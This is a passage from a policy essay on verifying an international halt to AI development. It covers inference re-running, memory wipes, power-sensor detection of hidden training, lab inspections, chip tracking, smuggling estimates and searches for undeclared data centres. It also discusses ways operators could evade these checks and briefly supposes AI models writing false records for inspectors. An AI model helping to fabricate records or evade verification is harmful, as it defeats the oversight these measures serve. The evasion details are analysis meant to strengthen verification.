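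*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows how to remove the tolerance. Inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly, without slowing the servers, if the operator records details such as the type of chip, the exact weights and the number of requests processed together. The result covers Nvidia systems that avoid certain operations whose order can vary. Clymer thought governments could probably set up re-running with a year's lead time, but the prototypes he knew of left about 1 percent of traffic open to leaks, and his standard is below 0.01 percent. Exact reproduction looks like the most direct way to meet that standard.

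#### Wiping memory and filling the machines

A memory wipe removes any undeclared data from the accused's servers. Inspectors have the machines fill their memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then request randomly chosen pieces of it and time the responses. A server that had kept space for something else would have to fetch or recompute the missing pieces, so it would respond late. Afterwards the operator reloads the declared model.

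Clymer's standard is to wipe more than 99.99 percent of memory every few minutes, which he says may be impractical. Cankaya estimates that a group of servers would need tens of minutes to wipe its working memory and hours to wipe its drives, longer than the interval Clymer wants between wipes. A single wipe at the start of a halt is more realistic. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun memory-wiping experiments, which Cankaya describes as early-stage.

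The last of Clymer's candidates is proof of work or proof of memory. Inspectors re-run a sample of the declared requests, measure the processing or memory they take, estimate the total for the whole site, and compare that with the site's capacity. If the declared work accounts for 96 percent of capacity, only 4 percent is left for anything else, which would meet Clymer's standard of more than 95 percent. But if customers are using only 60 percent, the other 40 percent is unexplained even when the operator is honest. The accused could eliminate much of this unexplained capacity by switching off the racks that its customers don't need.

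When he wrote the essay, Clymer thought this method was probably practical but had "lots of snags", and he knew of no robust demonstration. After further thought and discussion, he added a note that it was feasible to develop the stricter checks at short notice, and that he expected prototypes of some of them within a few months. He named proof of memory and re-running as the two that would probably work.

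### What the tests of 2026 found

A laboratory test published in November suggests that a sensor could help verify both a shutdown and an inference-only rule. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He built a statistical model of the current while the chip was idle or running inference, the two permitted states, and had software flag anything that differed from it. The software was given no examples of training.

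Kimpson's detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson also summarizes two other studies from 2026, in which software learned from labeled examples of training and inference. The software reached 97 percent accuracy in one study and 98 percent in the other, but did much worse against some disguises that the examples had not covered.

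These results are impressive for a cheap sensor, but they come from one chip running a very small model, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it. The method also needs a clean recording of permitted work for comparison. An incomplete recording makes the monitor raise alarms almost constantly, and a corrupted one can make it miss training without any outward sign.

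False alarms would be another difficulty at a real site. If 100,000 chips each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is estimated from a single false alarm. Inspectors could also look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alert, but nobody has shown that this works in a full data center.

Companies have commercial reasons to develop some of these tools, since they also want to know if someone has tampered with their models. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organization FAR.AI, Anthropic has committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign each output so that others could trace it to a particular set of weights.

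### Shutdown or inference only?

A full shutdown is the easiest halt to verify at the known sites, but it is also the most expensive. If the accused's companies earn $50 billion a year from AI services, a shutdown would cost them almost $1 billion a week in sales. It would also harm the hospitals, banks and government offices that rely on the models. An inference-only rule would preserve most of those sales, so the accused could offer it more readily and keep it up for longer.

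The shutdown is clearly faster to check, because inspectors could begin once they reached the sites with meters and seals. Under an inference-only rule, technicians could start removing cables almost as soon, but the stronger checks need equipment that exists only as designs and small prototypes. Cankaya wants a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, but nobody has yet met these goals at a working data center.

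Verifying what computers are calculating is much harder than counting them or confirming that they are off. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides had checked and trusted. This is consistent with Scher and Thiergart's view that inspectors could start work immediately, because the two assessments concern different tasks. Even perfect verification of an inference-only rule would not stop the accused's models from working on their successors.

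I would therefore start with a shutdown and let inference resume in stages. The accused could keep a few halls open from the first day for services that people's safety depends on, with inspectors present and the fast cables removed. The other halls would stay sealed until the stronger checks were ready, and each would reopen with only as many racks as its customers needed. If a hall then failed a check, the accused could cut its power again while the others stayed open.

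## Emergency inspection of data centers and laboratories

Cutting the power to a data center stops its chips, but doesn't show what they did in the weeks before, which the accuser will want to know before it calls off an attack. It also depends on the accused state admitting foreigners to the site. Most plans for AI agreements assume that states would allow this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these plans. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice when it suspects cheating.

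### From the gate to the chip halls

An inspection begins with a notice that names the site and the time. Existing treaties allow very different delays between the notice and the visit, but even a short delay gives the accused state time to delete files. It could hardly remove the chips from a large data center without a line of trucks that satellites would see. An accused state that wants credit for its offer should therefore order its companies to stop deleting records and leave all equipment in place from the moment it makes the offer.

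Inspectors also need paperwork before they arrive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a procedure for checking that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. The company sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the team. Inspectors need the inventory to tell which chips are missing.

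Inspectors first secure the site's exits. They search departing vehicles, seal unneeded doors, and have technicians disconnect or monitor the data cables that leave the building. This can establish that whatever was inside when they arrived is still there. They then compare the building with its plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, does this to rule out hidden rooms and piping, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centers, ideally during construction. In an emergency the building already exists, so inspectors would have to measure its walls and follow the power cables.

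Inspectors next check the chips by picking racks at random and comparing serial numbers with the inventory. If one chip in a hundred were missing or fake, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At two minutes a chip, three pairs of inspectors could finish in less than four hours.

Serial number labels can be put on fake equipment, however. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators had already shipped the real servers, so they filled the racks with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer labels and serial numbers. One of the men posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of the people who meet them,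 look for tampered labels, and test whether the equipment works. A video tour would be quicker to arrange than a visit, but they consider it easier to stage, especially now that AI can generate the footage.

Inspectors check power and network records last in this part of the visit. These records can show when the site was busy and how much data entered or left, but they reveal little about the purpose of the work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt, suggests in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper that if inspectors can briefly watch known jobs run, they can learn what harmless work looks like on the meters and use that pattern as a reference afterwards. According to the commentary on MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), monitoring power, heat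 and bandwidth at the perimeter would give only "some clues."

### Why a computation is harder to trace than uranium

Nuclear inspectors have a great advantage over AI inspectors. They can wipe a wall with a cotton cloth and send it to a laboratory, where a microscopic particle may show that someone enriched uranium in the room, and to what level. Such particles can remain in the room for years, and the plant's managers can't easily alter them.

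A chip used to train a forbidden model is physically the same as one used to forecast the weather. Later work overwrites its memory, and the owners can carry the model away on a drive. Inspectors can measure the chips' activity directly only after they arrive, so they have to rely on records or people to learn about earlier computing.

The most useful record is probably the job log. In a large data center, a program called a scheduler assigns chips to each job and logs who submitted it, how many chips it used and for how long. Code repositories store every change to the laboratory's software with its author and time, and other systems save the results of experiments. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists such logs, training records, code and signs of tampering with the chips among the things inspectors could examine.

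Inspectors can check one record against another, such as a job log against electricity meter readings. A hall of 10,000 chips has 1.68 million chip-hours available in a week. If the job log accounts for 1.2 million, the chips should have been idle about 29 percent of the time, and the meter should have recorded lower power use during those hours. If the meter stayed near full load all week, the log is incomplete.

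Wasil and colleagues warn that an operator could doctor the logs, conceal code, or finish the work in an organization not registered as an AI developer. They also think inspectors would probably need chips that keep their own activity logs to detect an unauthorized training run. Doctoring one log is easy. It used to take many people to falsify scheduler records, repositories, power bills and months of staff messages so that they all agreed, but a laboratory with very capable AI could have its models write most of the false history.

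The team can leave cameras behind, which would show whether anyone moved the chips or opened a sealed cabinet. The draft treaty goes further and requires inspectors to stay at the declared sites. As a precedent for constant supervision of private business, its commentary cites American meat producers, who can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. But an inspector in a chip hall can't see what the chips are calculating, and the person who started the job may be at a laptop in another city.

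### Whole-Lab Inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes a method called Whole-Lab Inspection and credits Dan Hendrycks with the basic idea. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries, with broad physical access to offices and data centers. They could also read, but not alter, the companies' internal communications, worklogs, code repositories and compute telemetry (automatic records of what the chips are doing).

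According to the essay, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and routinely save logs of experiments and submitted jobs. Inspectors would question staff and examine hardware by hand. AI agents, either the company's own or trusted ones from outside, would search these records and pass anything suspicious to a person.

To prevent an intelligence explosion, inspectors would look first at the jobs using the most compute and check whether they were research into more capable models. They would track how much compute the company spent on running its own models internally, limit how long agents could work without a person, and make sure that no model could start a training run or approve a release. The same access could support limits on post-training, which follows a model's initial training, with exceptions for safety work. It could also let inspectors confirm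 that a data center was equipped only for inference. Chip makers' records would be the main way to find projects outside the inspected companies. According to the essay, the whole arrangement should give better technology many years to mature.

AI Frontiers claims that all of this is possible "without needing a single new invention". That is true of the access itself, since a company can give an inspector a desk and a read-only account as easily as it can a new employee. But the accused's software writes the records, and its administrators decide what a read-only account displays. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use but also cites a four-level scale for AI audits by Miles Brundage and colleagues. The top level combines short-notice visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring for active deception, and Brundage's group judged it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".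 An accuser considering an attack would want something close to that level.

The amount of reading is another difficulty. If 5,000 employees each write 40 messages a day, and an inspector can read 1,000 a day, it would take 200 inspectors to keep up with the messages alone. AI agents produce far longer logs. The inspectors would have to rely on AI to do most of the reading. If they used the accused party's own agents, that party could have trained them to overlook certain things. An outside model would have to run inside the laboratory on computers that both sides trusted, and nobody has yet shown that such a system works between rival states.

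Inspectors could probably verify parts of a ban on autonomous AI research. Companies have records of whether a person or a model launched a training run and how much compute they used for internal inference. But a company could comply by having an employee approve two hundred of the model's proposals in a morning. Inspectors who looked first at the largest jobs would also miss the small experiments behind many algorithmic advances. They would often have to judge whether a person or a model was leading the work, and the same judgment makes Anthropic's own figures uncertain.

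Whole-Lab Inspection is more convincing as a check on a halt. If the halt bans all training, inspectors who find a training job don't need to ask what it was for.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff know things that logs don't record. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude electricians and suppliers, who might also notice something odd. If 300 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 95 percent. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would fall to 18 percent.

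Interviews can expose a violation that nobody means to reveal. Inspectors might separately ask six engineers what they worked on last Tuesday, then compare their answers with the job log. The two sides would agree on the range of questions in advance to protect trade secrets. Interviews could be quite effective on the first day of a crisis, because the accused side would have had little time to coach its staff.

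A whistleblower has to speak deliberately, which is much more dangerous. Encrypted messages offer little protection to an employee whose state may have put a camera in the room or spyware on the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular visits to a nearby building that the verifier has secured. The accused would have to send all the relevant employees, and each would stay equally long so that nobody stood out. Inside, employees could use a screen hidden from the company's representative to read what the company had declared about their own work and say whether it was true. Rewards and asylum could encourage people to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information leads to. To discourage false accusations, the verifier could pay only after it had independent confirmation.

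This depends on people who have good reason to fear their own government. Asylum is of limited use to an engineer whose parents and children remain at home, and a promise of immunity is only as reliable as the state that makes it. Fear also undermines the assumption that employees decide independently whether to report. A threat that silences one will probably silence the others, so the accuser learns very little if 300 frightened people report nothing.

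Baker and colleagues accept that a state might restrict the secret to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and that automation could reduce the number of people involved. There would then be fewer witnesses just as the danger grew. Some would remain, including senior managers and the staff who maintain the data centers.

### What an inspection gives away

Almost everything that helps inspectors judge compliance would also help a rival or a saboteur.

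| What inspectors see | What it tells them about compliance | What else it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip halls and inventories | Whether the declared chips are present | How much compute the state could mobilize in a war |
| Power, cooling and network layout | Whether the site could support undeclared work | Where an attack or a cyberattack would do the most damage |
| Job logs | Which projects used the chips, and when | The pace of research, and any work for the military or intelligence services |
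| Code repositories | What the experiments were for | The algorithms behind the laboratory's lead |
| Staff, in private interviews | Whether their accounts match the records | Whom to recruit, bribe or threaten |

The model weights may be what a rival would most want to steal. Whole-Lab Inspection doesn't ask for them, but inspectors who know the buildings and the software would have a much better idea of how to steal them. The AI Frontiers essay also gives the accused country a reason to fear sabotage. It suggests that if a country refused access, its rival could slow it down by poisoning its training data or attacking its chips. An inspector with access to telemetry and repositories would learn exactly where to do that.

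This problem predates AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states spend so much on weapons when an agreed limit would leave both sides better off. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. In their mathematical model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

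Real inspections reveal more than that, so a deal must let inspectors see enough to deter cheating but not so much that their own government would rather attack than keep the agreement. Suppose the accused would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 15 if caught. It will comply only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the accuser values peace under the deal at 50 and an attack, given what it knows today, at 35.

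A tour of the chip halls might detect cheating 40 percent of the time and raise the value of an attack to 42. The accused would be safe from attack but free to cheat. Full access to the laboratory might detect cheating 90 percent of the time but raise the value of an attack to 55, so the accuser would do better by attacking. A deal is possible only if someone can design an inspection between the two, such as one that detects cheating 70 percent of the time and raises the value of an attack to no more than 47. No such inspection exists if the trade-off between detecting cheating and limiting the value of an attack is severe.

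The security risk of an inspection depends largely on what Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" secrets, those kept in the same place as the thing inspectors need to see. A civilian factory in an open society has few, but a data center that serves chatbot customers, weapons designers and an intelligence agency has many. Inspectors also need to look closely at the data center because its permitted work so resembles forbidden work.

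### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to confirm that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Iraq's Special Security Office both hid the weapons programs and protected Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal illegal work, but he also lived in them, so inspectors couldn't do their job without learning how he could be attacked. Coe and Vaynman find that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. American officials mostly read the obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide.

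Saddam's suspicion of the inspectors had some basis. Gellman (1999) reported in *The Washington Post* that US intelligence had for three years placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the UN teams without UNSCOM's knowledge. The equipment was part of the monitoring system. Springer explains in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that American technicians installed relays in 1996 to carry pictures from the inspectors' cameras to Baghdad. They reportedly fitted the relays with hidden antennas that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units.

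UNSCOM itself also eavesdropped to find hidden weapons. Officials told Time that its inspectors had carried scanners around Iraq in backpacks. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States gave UNSCOM's chairman the parts of the intercepts that concerned weapons and kept other material. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that US officials denied any joint plot to overthrow Saddam and described the intelligence they received as a byproduct of the inspectors' mission. The officials blamed Iraq for having the same institutions guard both the weapons and the regime.

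That excuse accurately describes the trade-off. Even an honest search for weapons would have collected information about Saddam's security, and someone in Washington would have wanted it. Coe and Vaynman even claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is hard to prove, because other accounts hold that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. For an AI laboratory, the hidden antennas may be the most worrying detail, because inspectors would want to leave equipment like camera relays in a data center.

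### Can inspectors see less and still learn enough?

Supporters of intrusive inspection reply first that it would give a rival little that it couldn't already get. AI Frontiers points out that AI researchers often change employers, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs in company chat. Spies can also bribe or coerce employees, or break in through software and hardware suppliers.

This is partly true, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. If the accuser could steal everything, it would already know whether the accused was racing, and there would be no crisis. Stolen information is usually partial and late, while inspectors get information that is current and organized. The argument also covers only trade secrets, so it would not reassure a government worried about missile targets.

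The two sides can limit what inspectors see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. The 1987 treaty had narrower rules. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. AI Frontiers cites Russian and American inspections of each other's warheads as a precedent for reading worklogs, but those inspectors only counted the warheads and didn't get to read the design files.

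Diplomats call limits on what inspectors may see at sensitive sites "managed access." MIRI's draft treaty would give foreign inspectors less physical access to such sites and use more automated checks there. Managed access is harder to arrange for computing than for chemistry. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that receives a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. In an AI inspection, those measures would hide most of what the inspectors had come to see.

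The accused might accept neutral inspectors more readily. After the revelations about UNSCOM, a UN panel recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. But UNSCOM was a UN body, and its leaders said they had not known about the hidden antennas, so the accused would need to vet the equipment as well as the people. Inspectors could, for instance, bring twice as many devices as they needed and let the accused choose half at random to take apart. Finding neutral experts could also be difficult, since much of the world's experience with the largest models is in American and Chinese companies.

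The last reply is that computers could carry out the inspection, as in Cankaya's sealed room, which releases a result but not the code behind it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) makes this separation a general requirement he calls "filterability". The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley cites early work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile state.

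Daley also warns that small disclosures add up. A series of bare confirmations that a laboratory has followed the rules may reveal the timing of its experiments, especially to an analyst who also has satellite images and hiring data. The inspected state has to consider what future AI systems could infer from the stored answers, so it restricts those answers. The accuser then becomes less certain and asks for more access. Better AI tools can make this worse because they help with spying as well as with detecting cheating.

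### Whether the leader or the follower loses more

The leader has more algorithmic secrets to lose, so equal access to code would favor the follower. Suppose the leader has found a way to train a model with a fifth of the usual compute. A rival that learns the method from the leader's repository could get five times as much training from its own chips, while the leader would learn much less from the follower's code. Daley expects a follower to welcome monitoring but sees little reason for a leader to accept it if the lead could bring lasting dominance. He thinks reciprocal monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead would last.

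A country that is behind in AI has different secrets to protect. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had. The Admiralty admitted that stocks of some war materials had sunk to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. A government that has boasted about its AI program may likewise want to hide a half-empty data center. It may also have chips that it obtained in breach of American export rules.

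In this crisis, though, showing weakness can protect the accused. If the accuser wrongly believes that the accused is weeks from a decisive lead, the accused has a strong reason to open its laboratories and show that its models are mediocre and its chips are busy serving customers, even though this would be embarrassing.

An accused state that really is ahead is in a harder position. Opening its code repositories would confirm the accuser's fear and help the accuser catch up, especially if the accuser's own laboratories kept working during the halt. The accused state would do better to offer powered-down data halls, sealed drives and interviews limited to a short list of questions, and to withhold its code until the methods for inspecting it in a sealed room were ready. It could also ask that inspectors stay out of AI development for a year or two afterwards, though nothing could stop them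 from telling their own government what they had seen.

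## Counting chips and looking for undeclared data centers

Inspectors can seal drives and question staff only at sites they know about, so the accuser will also ask what the accused has elsewhere. Compute accounting is supposed to answer that, but it involves two separate tasks, finding all the chips and showing that they did only the declared work. A state could list all its chips but lie about what they were doing, or keep accurate job logs for nine halls and leave a tenth undeclared.

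### Following chips from the factory

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory, because few companies can make them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to its data center, and to halt production at any factory where tracking fails.

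To trace chips already sold, investigators would start with the sales records of chip companies and server makers. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have them review several years of these records. It assumes that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

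Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, has done part of this work by using public sources to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten give its total as 20.2 million, apparently in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. Epoch matched 15.7 million of these to an owner, but it had found the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. It was looking only for the largest sites, and inspectors could ask owners where their other chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a fuller search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

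Serial numbers let investigators compare what a company bought with what it has. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia itself counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The comparison doesn't show where the other 50,000 or so are, or whether anyone broke the law. C4ADS (2026) used procurement and shipping records to trace restricted chips, and describes a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China.

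Customs data offer another comparison, because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain some of it.

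Tracing single shipments finds much less. C4ADS identified 50 shipments, worth a total of about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers, worth $13 million, that the shipper had declared as computer components, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). If each server held eight chips, a common design, the seizure stopped 576 chips.

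### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch made two estimates of how much compute was smuggled into China. The first started from indictments and news reports about chips diverted from legal channels, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Nearly half come from the Super Micro case. Epoch discounted this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected cases, assuming that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted compute is detected. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second estimate multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese gray market by the volume each handled, which gave about 700,000.

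The combined estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would be about a fifth of China's stock at the low end of that range and more than half at the high end. Epoch cites an earlier estimate of 452,000 by the newsletter ChinaTalk. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organization, had estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

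Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Epoch notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so Beijing could order owners to register them without making anyone admit to a crime under Chinese law. The larger obstacle is that the list would expose breaches of US export rules. If Washington is the accuser and wants a complete inventory, it may have to promise not to use the list to enforce those rules.

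An inventory of one country's territory also misses chips that its companies rent abroad. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by Fortune (2025). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies offer about 9 million of the world's H100-equivalents for rent. China's share of those rentals isn't publicly known, and ChinaTalk argues that Washington can't know how China uses rented compute unless cloud companies have to check who their customers are. A halt would have to cover rented chips too. American cloud companies could quickly close the accounts of known Chinese laboratories, but they would need more time to identify shell companies.

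### How large the two stocks are

Epoch estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If the same shares applied at the end of 2025, the United States had about 14.5 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total higher, at 2.7 million, including estimated access to Western clouds. A second count, based on the work that Chinese companies do with AI, came to 2.8 million, though its author admits that the close match could be luck.

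| | Best estimate, in H100-equivalents | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World stock, end of 2025 | About 20 million | About a million may have no traceable owner |
| United States, end of 2025 | About 14.5 million | Assumes that the 72 percent share held at that date |
| China, end of 2025 | About 2 million | 1.5 to 2.8 million, counting only the uncertainty about smuggling |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
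| Huawei's output in 2026 | Under 4 percent of Nvidia's | Depends mainly on the supply of memory |

These figures go out of date fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, it will reach the equivalent of about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026, and a complete list from a year earlier would cover two-fifths of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, about as much as China's whole stock at the end of 2025.

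Foreign sales records don't cover the chips China makes itself. Huawei's Ascend processors are the leading Chinese AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that if the Chinese manufacturer SMIC gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei, it could make tens of millions of them a year. But the processors are of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory, and China makes little of that memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Verifiers estimating Huawei's output should therefore count memory before processors.

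A small share of Nvidia's output can be a large number of chips. If the world adds 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia makes half of them, 4 percent of Nvidia's output is 600,000, almost as many as Epoch's estimate of all the chips smuggled through 2025. Legal exports could matter more than either of these amounts, although the U.S. government would have a record of them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 at the earliest.

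### Looking for the buildings

Satellites can search for data centers without sales records, and the best sign is cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents as a building of about 2,000 square meters that draws 10 megawatts and has tall cooling towers. The towers make it stand out, because only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have one. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, however, can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

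The threshold of 10,000 rests on one open-source study by Joshua Clymer, who also wrote the essay on slowing AI training. His software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but for this threshold Koopmanschap and Barten assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. They don't think the accuser can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the accused is trying to hide them, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

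Even a known data center's computing power is hard to estimate from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, based partly on satellite images of its cooling equipment. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice the figure in Koopmanschap and Barten's example, because Huawei's Ascend chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. If the data center secretly contained Nvidia chips instead, the same cooling equipment could support about 170,000 H100-equivalents.

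Electricity records help identify large users, and a data center's steady demand, day and night, distinguishes it from an office block. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. MIRI's draft treaty suggests sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to confirm it isn't a data center. That is practical for smelters, but millions of commercial customers use as much power as a 100-chip cluster. Wasil and colleagues add that a state could hide a data center inside a power plant, where the electricity never reaches the public grid, or pump the heat into a large body of water.

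*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. It finds this technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Construction would need a conspicuous marine operation, though satellites would struggle to find the finished site. A mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be easiest of all because trucks and workers come and go there anyway, so the accuser should probably worry more about such buildings than about the seabed.

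### Who can see more

The United States knows more about China's supply chain than China knows about America's. Nvidia and its main competitors are American, and the key suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands already work within US export rules, so Washington can find out what these companies legally sold to China. It has little information about chips once they are inside the country, or about chips made by Huawei. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because information about China's computing infrastructure is so limited.

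China can't order Nvidia or TSMC to hand over their records, but it can read what American companies publish. Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips from company disclosures, analysts' figures and capital spending, and a Chinese analyst could do the same. Five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so if accused, the United States could account for most of its stock by getting those five to produce their inventories. China would still have to trust the American companies' records.

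The same percentage error would also miss far more chips in the United States than in China. Five percent of the US stock at the end of 2025 was about 725,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of China's entire stock. China could therefore have good reason to worry about a margin of error in the US count that the United States would accept in China's.

### Accounting for the hours of known chips

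Once inspectors have found the chips, they can total the hours the chips worked and subtract the hours the declared work required. Baker and colleagues would base the total on measurements such as electricity use, recorded by power sensors. They would estimate the required hours by combining re-runs of sample jobs with a workload model, a program that predicts how long a job should take on given hardware and how much power it should draw.

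Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, and its sensors show that all of them were busy for 30 days. That makes 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 30). The declared jobs needed 6.5 million, according to the workload model. The remaining 700,000 chip-hours, or 9.7 percent, are unexplained, and are equivalent to about 970 chips running for the whole month.

Whether that is suspicious depends on the model's error. If its estimate could be wrong by 10 percent in either direction, the declared jobs needed between 5.85 million and 7.15 million hours. The unexplained share could then be almost 19 percent or less than 1 percent, so the inspectors have learned very little. If the error is only 2 percent, at least 7.9 percent of the hours are unexplained, and the accused needs to account for them. The explanation may be innocent, such as jobs that crashed and had to be restarted, but the logs should record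 this.

A dishonest operator can also exploit the model, because the same training job can take fewer hours if engineers tune it better. Suppose the declared jobs would take 6.5 million hours if the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, but the operator has found an undisclosed way to run them at 44 percent. The jobs then take only 5.9 million hours. The operator can use the other 600,000 for secret work, and the model will count them as explained. Baker and colleagues therefore want the model to predict the best possible efficiency, not just typical efficiency, and list this among the unsolved research problems. An operator can also pad a job with useless or repeated operations and skip them when nobody is checking.

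Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a violation, and warn that the argument is not simple. If inspectors can't explain 5 percent of the hours on a national fleet of 2 million H100-equivalents, the unexplained hours equal the full capacity of ten undeclared sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each. After a full shutdown, this problem arises only when the two sides let inference resume.

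### What hidden chips are worth

The accuser needs to know how much the accused could do with chips that a search missed. Suppose the accused has hidden 5 percent of its fleet, and the training run that the accuser fears would take 3 months on the whole fleet. At the same efficiency, the hidden chips alone would need 60 months (3 ÷ 0.05).

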